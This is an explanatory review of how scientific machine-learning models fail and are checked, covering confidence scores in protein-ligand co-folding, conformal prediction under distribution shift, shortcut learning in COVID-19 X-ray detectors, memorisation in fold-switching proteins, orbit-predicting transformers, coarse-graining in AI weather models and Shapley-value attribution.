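AlphaFold 3's confidence was barely better than guessing on two of the targets and slightly worse on the third. The mutation tests showed a similar weakness, a missing "does not bind" answer, but with hypothetical proteins rather than real molecules and laboratory results. Boltz-2's predicted binding strength did far better, about as well as docking overall, though docking is roughly 10,000 times faster. The comparison may favour docking, because the molecules were chosen for testing by their docking scores. This bias is reduced because the original searches also tested some molecules with mediocre and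 poor scores, to see how the score relates to the chance of binding.

A prospective test can't be repeated on later models once its answers are public. The Mac1 researchers withheld their structures during peer review so that no new model could train on them. The MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues used as an unfamiliar case is no longer one for Boltz-2, because it predates that model's training cutoff. Hasyim found that Boltz-2 reproduces the complex's measured pose to within 0.5 ångströms, probably because it memorized the structure.

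## Whether a model can signal that it is likely to be wrong

A benchmark measures how often a model is right, but a chemist with one new molecule needs to know whether the prediction for that molecule is right, and usually has no measurement to check it against. Many models therefore come with a signal meant to warn of errors. Some signals measure how unfamiliar the input is, and others measure the model's uncertainty, meaning how wide a range of answers it leaves open. Either kind can be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong.

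### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven co-folding models on the Runs N' Poses benchmark, with 25 predictions per complex from each model. The complex 7LY6 scores only 4.6 out of 100 for similarity to the training data, but every model placed its ligand correctly all 25 times. The complex 7UY4 scores 90.2, yet four of the six models with predictions for it never placed the ligand correctly. One of those four, Protenix, gave 25 scattered predictions, a sign of uncertainty even though the complex was similar to the training data.

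A model can also be uncertain about an unfamiliar input and still predict accurately. Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*, trained neural networks to predict the forces on atoms in sodium at 2,000 K, then tested them at 300 K. Their uncertainty signal flagged all of the 300 K data. But the average error was lower at 300 K (0.006 electronvolts per ångström) than at 2,000 K (0.011), because the forces are weaker in cooler sodium. As a share of the force, the error was larger at 300 K, so whether the flag was a false alarm depends on whether the user cares about absolute or relative error.

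A confident error on an unfamiliar input is the most dangerous case, because nothing prompts the user to check. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways of giving a 95% interval around a prediction. In one test, models trained on building designs with glazing ratios of up to 25% had to predict heating needs at 40%. Several methods used decision trees, which sort inputs by thresholds such as "more than 15% glazing" and give the same answer and interval to every input beyond the last threshold. Two of these methods therefore predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for 25% glazing, when the true average was 25.4. The tree-based intervals contained the right answer only 2% to 4% of the time.

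Models can also be wrong on inputs that resemble their training data. In another of these tests, models fitted to data from before December converted readings from a cheap air-quality sensor into carbon monoxide levels. Nearly all the winter readings fell within the earlier range, but winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relation between reading and gas level. Checks on the inputs alone cannot detect such a change. From December to March, one method's 95% intervals contained the correct level only 69% to 74% of the time.

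### Disagreement among models

One common signal comes from training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Fonea and colleagues trained 25 networks of the same design on simulations of solid aluminium at 300 K, giving each network a different random 80% of the data. The prediction for an atom is the average force, F̄, and the disagreement in each direction is the standard deviation

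U = √[(1/25) × Σ (Fₘ − F̄)²],

where Fₘ is the force that network m predicts. If the training data determine the answer well, leaving out a fifth of them makes little difference. If they don't, each network's answer depends more on which fifth it missed.

The raw disagreement was misleading because it grew with the size of the forces. For networks trained on hot metal, it was lower on unfamiliar cool metal than on familiar data. Fonea and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the typical predicted force. They set a threshold that only 2.5% of familiar data exceeded, and this flagged 97% of the data on aluminium at 2,000 K.

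They also tested the networks on a slab of aluminium. Unlike atoms inside a solid, atoms at a surface do not have neighbours on every side, and the training data contained no surfaces. Both the disagreement and the error rose sharply for atoms at the slab's two surfaces. A chemist simulating reactions on a metal surface could therefore use the disagreement to identify atoms whose predicted forces are in doubt.

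However, the scaled disagreement was a poor guide to the size of the error on any single prediction. It also cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. If three networks predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, their disagreement is the same whether the right answer is 2 or 5.

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested whether disagreement among four networks that predict molecular energies signals error, using 3.76 million molecules held out from training. The signal was weak. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.229, where 1 would mean that both put the molecules in the same order. Labelling the half with more disagreement unreliable was correct for 57.6% of molecules. Labelling every prediction reliable would have been correct for 60%, while labelling a random half unreliable, a somewhat fairer comparison, would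 have been correct for only 50%.

A small classifier, trained to recognise predictions with large errors from the energy model's internal representation of each atom, did better. It classified 71.6% of the molecules correctly, and 93.2% of those in the 24% for which it was most confident. The test molecules were new but not chosen to be far from the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on molecules that are. Mehdi and colleagues cite a finding that disagreement can level off or even fall as errors grow outside the training distribution.

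Disagreement among an ensemble's networks can still help rank cases by their likely error. In the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues, the width of an ensemble's intervals had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the error. But its 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the right answer only 60% of the time.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Chemists use applicability domains, which flag an input if its descriptors are far from the training data. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler argue that a detector should consider the prediction as well as the input.

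1. Train the prediction model as usual.
2. Train a separate diffusion model on the same pairs of inputs and correct outputs, so that it can estimate how likely any pair is.
3. For a new input x, compute the prediction ŷ and then the likelihood of the pair, p(x, ŷ).
4. Flag the case if the logarithm of this likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a sample of training cases.

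The logarithm splits into two parts:

log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x).

p(x) measures how familiar the input is, and p(ŷ | x) measures how plausible the prediction is for that input. In a test on fluid flows, input familiarity alone failed to signal large errors. One group of flows had the highest input likelihood, but the prediction model made large errors on them because they were hard to predict. The joint likelihood of the input and prediction was clearly related to the error.

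In a test on real weather data, the prediction model, trained to forecast humidity over South America 12 hours ahead, did worse over Australia and Oceania, and badly over Africa and Asia. The detector flagged most of the Australian cases and all of the African and Asian ones. It had a 99.2% chance of scoring a case with a large error as more suspect than a case with a small error. For outlining tumours in brain scans, that chance was 80.8%.

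The humidity result is weaker evidence that the method can find bad forecasts within an unfamiliar region. Errors were larger on the other continents, so a detector that merely recognised South America would also have scored well. Raonić and colleagues also argue mathematically that a high likelihood limits the error, while a low likelihood allows a large error but does not imply one. But the limit holds with high probability only for data from the training distribution, so the case for using the method elsewhere rests on experiments like these.

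### Confidence scores in co-folding models

Co-folding models produce confidence scores along with their structures. During training, part of the network learns to predict how far the model's structures will be from the measured ones. One score, pLDDT, estimates local accuracy. Another, ipTM, runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how accurately the model has placed the molecules relative to each other. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) notes that a high ipTM for a ligand does not establish that the ligand binds. AlphaFold 3 kept many high-confidence poses even after researchers had destroyed the binding site.

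A score might help a chemist choose the best of several predictions, or decide whether to trust the chosen one. Broster and colleagues found that ipTM hardly helped with choosing. Picking the prediction with the highest ipTM gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random. One reason is that for about three-quarters of the complexes, a model's 25 predictions were all correct or all wrong.

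A score for how closely the 25 predicted poses agree was used to decide whether to trust a prediction. The score is 1 minus half the average distance, in ångströms, between each pose and the three poses most similar to it, counting any distance above 2 ångströms as 2. If the three nearest poses are always 0.2 ångströms away, the score is 0.9. If no two poses are within 2 ångströms of each other, it is 0.

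| | ipTM | Agreement among 25 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a correct prediction scores above a wrong one | 75.7% | 86.6% |
| Correct predictions in the top-scoring tenth | 92.1% | 96.1% |
| Correct predictions in the bottom-scoring tenth | 27.3% | 5.8% |

Agreement was also informative for inputs unlike the training data. Among cases in the top quarter for agreement but the bottom quarter for similarity to the training data, 169 of 205 predictions were correct. Broster and colleagues' score could not detect the other 36 as errors, because a model can predict the same wrong pose every time.

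Confidence scores are even less reliable for some kinds of molecule. *PRETZEL* (2026) tested four models on 285 cyclic peptides, which are short protein-like chains closed into a ring. At best, ipTM explained about a quarter of the variation in error, and many predictions with a score above 0.8 were more than 5 ångströms off. That test used the score for the whole complex, which can be high when the model places several protein chains correctly but gets the peptide wrong. For drugs that hold two proteins together, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) found in *CONFIDE* a rank correlation of 0.42 between pLDDT and accuracy. Adding a measure taken from the network's internal states raised the correlation to 0.73.

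### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build intervals with a guaranteed success rate. The user sets aside some cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and computes the model's error on each. With 99 calibration errors, a 90% interval is the new prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. In general, with n errors and an allowed miss rate α, the interval uses the error at rank

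k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

To see why this works, suppose the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It has a 90% chance of being in one of the first 90 places, and whenever it is, the interval contains the right answer. As Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) set out in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, the guarantee is

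1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The model does not have to be accurate, but the intervals will be wide if it is not. Their width can vary from case to case if the user first divides each error by the model's uncertainty estimate for that case. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5 and the estimate for a new case is 0.4, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 1. This helps with unfamiliar inputs only if the uncertainty estimate rises for them.

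The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the intervals miss the answer in every unusual case. Suppose that 5% of cases are unusual and the intervals miss the answer in all of them. If the intervals contain the answer in 94.7% of the other cases, the overall rate is 0.95 × 94.7%, or about 90%.

Calibrating separately on unusual inputs would fix this, but only if there are enough of them. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases, because with eight the formula requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist. A 99% interval needs at least 99. Separate calibration is therefore impossible for an event that has never happened, because there are no cases to calibrate on.

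The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Lawal and colleagues tested on seven engineering datasets what happens when they don't. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the right answer, and the average width of the intervals in the hardest tests as a fraction of the range of the data.

| Method | Familiar cases | Moderate shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
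|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. This explains its better coverage, but its intervals can become too wide to be useful. On one dataset, the intervals from an untuned version contained every correct value but were twice as wide as the range of the data.

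Another method, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and gives no prediction interval if too few do. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it gave no interval 98% of the time. This was appropriate because the calibration data contained no information about errors there. The few intervals it gave were not always reliable. For the strength of old concrete, it gave an interval 3% of the time, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

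Medical data show the same problem. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five models that predict the risk of kidney disease had a coverage target of 90%. Their coverage was 80% to 98% on one group of patients but less than 25% on another. A check for changed data may not reveal how serious the change is. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined several prediction tasks affected by COVID-19, where coverage after the change ranged from 12% to 100%. The detectors reported a change on every task, so they could not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

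### What to do with a flagged case

The best response to a flag is usually to get the answer another way. A chemist can run a quantum-mechanical calculation for a flagged molecule, then add the result to the training data. Lawal and colleagues also suggest using known physical constraints, such as the fact that a particular quantity can only rise with speed. If a whole group of cases is unfamiliar, as when a model moves to a new hospital, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting a new calibration set there.

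A model can be uncertain because it has seen too little relevant data or because the outcome varies, and more data helps only in the first case. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes in a model that predicts how altering a gene changes a cell. The model's confidence fell as more of the altered genes were new to it, and dropping the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy, whereas dropping 10% at random did not. For very unfamiliar genes, the model defaults to predicting an unaltered cell, which a biologist could mistake for a finding that the gene has no effect. The prediction therefore has to come with its evidence score, which is low when the model is using this default and high when the training data support a prediction of no effect.

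If checking flagged predictions is impractical, a chemist can discard them. Only 5.8% of the co-folding poses in the lowest tenth by agreement score were correct, so discarding that tenth would lose few correct poses. Discarding the lowest tenth by ipTM would lose more, since over a quarter of those poses were correct.

Checking only flagged cases will never uncover a confident error. To estimate how common such errors are, a scientist also has to check a random sample of unflagged cases. The users of the air-quality sensor would have needed a few reference measurements in December to discover that its intervals had stopped working.

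## Why a model performs well: four kinds of explanation

A model can score well on a test for at least four reasons. Its training data may have included the answers or close variants of them. It may use a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but is not what makes it right. It may have learned the mechanism that produces the outcomes. Or the problem may be easier than researchers thought. These explanations imply different results when researchers change the test.

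| Explanation | Change to make | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage or memorisation | Use test cases further from the training data | Accuracy falls |
| Shortcut | Remove or swap the cue | Accuracy falls |
| Learned mechanism | Change the conditions, such as the mass of a star | Accuracy holds |
| Easier problem | Use a simpler model or coarser data | Accuracy is as good as before |

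Several of these explanations can be true of one model, and no single test is decisive. On Runs N' Poses, for example, the co-folding models were less accurate on unfamiliar systems, but this alone did not prove memorisation.

### Leakage and recall

Leakage is a fault in how researchers split their data. Suppose a hospital has several X-rays of each patient. If some of a patient's images go into the training data and others into the test set, a model can score well by recognising the patient. Leakage can also happen when the training data and test set share no cases. Researchers who try 100 versions of a model on one test set and keep the best have used the test answers to choose it. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this can make the score's margin of error much wider, so the test set has to be larger.

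A model can memorise even when its training and test data are cleanly separated, and this may have happened with proteins that switch folds. Most proteins keep the same fold, but perhaps 4–5% can switch between two folds, for example by turning coiled stretches into flat sheets. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH does this when the protein binds to both a particular DNA sequence and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.

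AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and an alignment of related sequences. The alignment contains clues about which parts of the protein touch, because a mutation at one point of contact tends to occur with a mutation at the other. About 98% of the positions linked this way are close together in the structure. If AlphaFold2 works out structures from these links, it should be able to find the second fold of a protein that has two, even if that fold was not in its training data. If it instead uses the alignment to recall a similar training structure, it should find the second fold only when that fold was in its training data.

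Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, argue that AlphaFold-based methods rely on recall of their training data. In a test they describe, these methods generated about 300,000 structures for 92 proteins whose second fold was in the training data, and found the second fold for 35% of the proteins. They succeeded on one of seven proteins whose second fold was not in the training data. This difference is consistent with recall, but seven proteins are too few to establish it. If the true success rate were 35% in both groups, there would be a 23% chance of at most one success in seven.

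Stronger evidence is that AlphaFold2 found several second folds from a single sequence, without an alignment, and sometimes predicted structures that conflicted with strong links in the alignment. Bryant and Noé also retrained the AlphaFold2 architecture, as CFold, on data without the alternative structures. CFold predicted 57% of the alternative structures correctly, mostly those that involve small or moderate changes of shape, but it consistently failed on fold switchers. Memorisation is therefore a good explanation of AlphaFold2's successes on fold switchers but a poor one for many smaller changes.

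Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree about the role of the alignment. They sorted related sequences into 345 clusters and gave AlphaFold2 one cluster at a time. With 12 of the clusters, it produced known folds of RfaH or another fold switcher, Mad2, at least half the time. It succeeded less often when they shuffled the columns of the alignment, which should destroy the links, so they concluded that AlphaFold2 was using those links. Lee and Porter gave the same 12 clusters to CFold, and none of the 1,200 structures it produced matched experiment.

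Lee and Porter are involved in this dispute, and CFold may have failed because it handles small alignments badly. But both findings could be right, because the links in the alignment could help AlphaFold2 select a structure it memorized during training.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Because X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, the groups combined a small collection of them with a large collection from people without the disease. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so a network could get a perfect score by learning to tell the sources apart.

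In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested whether this had happened by training networks in the same way. Their positive images came from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images from a collection of 112,120 from one American hospital. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their performance on images from Valencia in Spain.

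DeGrave and colleagues checked two other possible causes of this loss. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler ones did no better in Spain. Many of the Spanish patients might have had no visible signs of the disease, but the loss remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then altered the cues they suspected. X-rays usually carry a marker for the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. They swapped the markers between a negative and a positive image. The odds the network gave for COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size, hardly any of 1,000 swaps had as large an effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top, where shoulders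 tended to be in positive images, and this raised the odds about 700-fold.

Testing in a new hospital will not reveal every shortcut. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both hospitals, a network can use signs of the patient's sex in both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in images from either source. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. They measured the loss of half the performance but not how much the remaining half depended on cues such as sex, so the rest of their conclusion is an inference.

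Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though the positive and negative cases in the Spanish data came from the same region. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that more data doesn't necessarily help either. If all the new positive images come from the same source as the old ones, the shortcut works as well as before.

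The detectors probably did little harm. DeGrave said in a 2021 account from the University of Washington's Allen School that it was safe to assume doctors rarely or never used them, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Researchers have since found ways to check the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of cue, and tests whether that cue alone can separate positive images from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast could do so in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

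### Orbits with and without Newton

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton found a law of force that explains the ellipses and applies to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's mechanics.

They simulated planets in 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On new solar systems it had an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it a new task, predicting the force on a planet. According to Newton, the strength of this force depends on the masses of the star and planet, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

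F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

If the network already represented these quantities, it should have needed few examples to learn the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a computer search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), none of which was Newton's. The search did find Newton's law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

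The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they look, because a search for a formula will return one even if the predictions are mostly noise. The comparison was also uneven, because a planet's positions alone contain little information about the strength of the force on it. That force is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit. Still, a network that applied Newton's law with the wrong mass should have predicted a force that weakens with distance, and three of the five formulas do not include distance. The network evidently did not use Newton's law in the new task.

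Vafa and colleagues found a hint in the board game Othello of what such networks learn instead. They took networks trained to predict the next move and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

### Two positions or a hundred

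In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins instead of entering it as an ordinary number, and the network represented each bin by a list of numbers that were random at the start of training. The lists for neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distance in Newton's law.

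Liu and colleagues trained transformers on plain coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

They then tested how well a linear formula could recover the force, or the shape of the ellipse, from each network's internal values.

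| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly, and with 100 it represented the ellipse. The network with 100 positions also made more accurate long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which distorts an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force calculated from two.

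The experiment shows that a small change in design can determine what a network represents, but every simulated star had the same mass, so it doesn't show that the network with two positions had learned a general law. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) reports a test with different stellar masses and orbit shapes. Physical guidance during training, such as having a network also predict angular momentum, improved its forecasts of orbits and helped networks predict the direction of the force under the new conditions. But direction is the easier part of Newton's law, since the force always points towards the star.

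There is a more positive result for simpler physics. The position and velocity of a weight on a spring form a pair of numbers, s, that changes at a rate As, where A is a fixed matrix. The exact solution is

s(t + Δt) = e^(AΔt) s(t).

IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study in which transformers trained on such oscillators calculated this matrix exponential internally. The study used four criteria to establish this, two correlational and two causal, which makes the evidence stronger than a correlation alone.

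### A right answer with the wrong physics

AI agents that do research can also give wrong reasons for correct results. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a simulation of a light detector in ice and asked them to find out whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons.

In three runs, agents measured what fraction of the light arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. With the particle 10 metres away, this fraction averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it separated them well. The agents wrongly attributed this difference to electrons producing a sharper initial burst of light. Muons produce the sharper burst, as 37% of the light from muons arrived in the first nanosecond after the first light reached the detector, compared with 17% for electrons.

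The agents' measure worked for another reason. Electrons produced much more light, including a few very late arrivals that made the event last longer, so most of the light fell within the first quarter of the event. This effect depended on the amount of light, and at 25 metres the fraction of light in the first quarter was 0.51 for both particles. An agent with the right explanation could have anticipated this.

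Eulig found a right result with a wrong or overextended explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with two other models. A result counted as right if the agent's method reproduced it on the agent's own data. New data from the same distance would probably not have exposed the error either, because the difference at 10 metres was real. Testing a claim under one neighbouring set of conditions exposed the overextended explanations. Exposing the wrong ones required a calculation with a measure already known to work, which a scientist investigating something new would not have. All 28 runs concerned one simulated detector, so the error rates may not apply to other fields.

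### Weather forecasts that run backwards

Weather forecasting may have been an easier problem than researchers thought. An old way to forecast from data is to find a past day when the whole atmosphere was nearly the same as today and see what followed. One estimate is that this would require 10³⁰ years of records. AI weather models forecast well after training on about 40 years, so they can't simply be matching today's atmosphere to a nearly identical past one.

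Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute much of this success to coarse-graining, the loss of small and fast detail in the training data. ERA5 does not resolve individual small storms, and most AI models use it at intervals of 6 to 24 hours. The researchers first tested the effects of coarse-graining by training networks to "backcast", or predict earlier weather from later weather. They used the same network and data as for forecasting but swapped the inputs and outputs.

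Backcasting should be practically impossible because the atmosphere dissipates energy and smooths out differences. Heat flow is a simple example. If a temperature pattern repeats k times over a given distance, its strength after time t is proportional to

e^(−κk²t),

where κ measures how fast heat spreads. Run backwards, the same equation makes any error in the pattern grow as e^(+κk²t). Even an error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error in a computer, becomes as large as 1 after a time of roughly 37/(κk²). In a pattern ten times finer, this happens 100 times sooner, so errors in the finest detail ruin the calculation almost at once.

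Yet backcasts were skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, and counted a prediction as skilful while the correlation stayed above 0.6, a conventional limit. Backcasting also worked on output from PlaSim, the climate model that Lancelin and colleagues used, so its success does not depend on how ERA5 blends in observations.

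A network that backcasts estimates which earlier state best fits the present one, rather than running the equations of the atmosphere in reverse, and it has been trained only on states that actually occur. The researchers also argue that coarse data omit much of the small-scale dissipation that makes the atmosphere irreversible. The dissipation that remains should make backcasts worst where it is strongest. In ERA5, the gap between forecasts and backcasts was indeed largest in the tropics, where rising moist air releases a lot of heat. The pattern was less consistent in PlaSim.

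### The missing butterfly effect

The butterfly effect is more than sensitivity to small errors. In ordinary chaos, an error of size ε grows as εe^(λt), with the same rate λ however small it is. Making the initial error ten times smaller always buys the same extra time, (ln 10)/λ, so better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In the atmosphere, smaller errors affect smaller features, which change faster. If each tenfold improvement buys only half as much extra time as the one before, starting with one day, the total gain can never exceed

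1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days.

Researchers look for this effect by starting many forecasts from very slightly different conditions and measuring how fast they diverge. In ICON, a German physics-based model, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Selz and Craig had found no such rapid early growth in AI models, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found none in their own forecasts or backcasts. Small differences still grew exponentially, so the networks were chaotic in the ordinary sense.

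The researchers looked for the cause using Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates weather on two scales. It has 8 slow variables for large weather systems and 256 fast ones for small features. They trained 12 networks of the same design, six for forecasts and six for backcasts. Some received only the slow variables and others both kinds, at intervals of 1, 5 or 10 steps of the original calculation.

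Networks given only the slow variables at the longest interval made accurate forecasts and usable backcasts and had no butterfly effect, like AI weather models. Networks given all the variables at every step behaved like the equations. Small errors grew very rapidly, backcasts blew up, and forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times as much error. The table shows how fast tiny errors in the slow variables grew, counting one Lorenz 96 time unit as five days.

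| System | Growth rate λ per unit of time | Time for an error to grow 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 21.9 | 5.5 hours |
| Network with all variables, every step | 26.8 | 4.5 hours |
| Network with slow variables, every step | 3.05 | 39 hours |
| Network with slow variables, every tenth step | 2.81 | 43 hours |

Removing the fast variables slowed the growth of errors about eightfold. The training data still reflected the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones. A network can learn that effect without calculating the fast variables, and so avoids the errors that come with them.

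However, part of the sevenfold difference in forecast error could come from a harder learning task rather than faster error growth. With data from every step, the networks given all the variables already had an error of 0.038 in the slow variables after a single step, compared with 0.0056 for networks given only the slow variables. The extra information should have made this prediction easier, so the networks given all the variables probably had trouble learning to predict 264 variables at once.

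### Pangu-Weather at one-hour steps

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested the idea on Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model. It consists of four networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. All four were trained on ERA5 data at the same spatial resolution. Forecasters normally combine them, using the 24-hour network for the longest steps, but the researchers ran each one alone. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour network for only 2.0. In the 1-hour network, tiny differences also grew rapidly, first in small features and then in larger ones, somewhat as they do in ICON.

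This result fits the coarse-graining explanation, but there is a simpler one. To forecast two days ahead, the 1-hour network takes 48 steps, feeding its output back in each time, while the 24-hour network takes two. Each step adds some error from the network itself, so the forecast could get worse even if the shorter interval revealed no new physics. Lorenz 96 gives some reason to take this simpler explanation seriously, because without the fast variables, a tenfold shorter interval barely changed how fast errors grew. The comparison is not exact, since ERA5 does contain some small-scale detail.

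The rapid growth of small differences could also be partly artificial. The 1-hour network can behave unphysically near the poles, and it produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains. In physics-based models, differences grow fastest where it is raining, but this was not always true of the network. Rounding errors on graphics chips can also imitate a butterfly effect, so the researchers used higher numerical precision and confirmed that identical starting states gave identical forecasts. They left out the regions nearest the poles when measuring overall growth, and they do not claim to have reproduced the real butterfly effect.

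The case for coarse-graining is therefore strongest in Lorenz 96, where the researchers could add or remove the small scales directly. With Pangu-Weather, they could vary only the time step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest using high-resolution global simulations in future work, because these contain small scales that researchers could remove gradually.

### When less physics gives better forecasts

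If the explanation is right, AI weather models are accurate partly because they depart from the physics of the atmosphere. A physics-based model with a finer grid can represent small storms, but it also reproduces the rapid growth of errors in them. An AI model trained on coarse data learns how small storms usually affect the large-scale weather without representing the storms themselves. Meteorologists have long made a similar simplification by removing sound waves from their equations, because sound takes a lot of computation and hardly affects the weather. Leaving out small storms is riskier because they affect the weather far more than sound does.

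There was a similar trade-off in the networks trained on orbits, where the one that represented ellipses predicted better than the one that represented forces. Adding realistic physics to a network may make its predictions worse, so modellers need to check whether they improve.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the model's use. The usual skill scores mainly measure large-scale weather, so a model can score better by ignoring small features that a local forecaster may care about. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing scales help explain why AI models have trouble with unprecedented extremes. They expect the most harm in long-term climate simulations, where models trained on coarse or daily-averaged data may lack physics that determines how the climate responds to change.

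## Methods for finding out what a trained model uses

Researchers explained the COVID-19 detectors and the orbit networks partly by training new models on altered data. Retraining a large model for every question is impractical, so scientists also need ways to examine a model that is already trained. They can estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, replace the model with one that people can understand, or study the numbers inside it.

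### Shapley values

A feature attribution method gives each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to one prediction. The most popular kind comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to share a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. Revealing feature i changes this average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), but the size of the change depends on which features came before. The Shapley value φᵢ is therefore an average over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. With M features there are M! orders, and

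φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of features that come before i in each order. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

There are two common ways to calculate v(S). The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the data, regardless of the known features' values. The observational version uses only values that occur together with the known ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much the two can differ. Suppose a model returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The table gives v(S) for a case where both are 1.

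| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, revealing x₁ always adds 0.5 and revealing x₂ never adds anything, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In the observational version, whichever feature is revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each feature is first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25.

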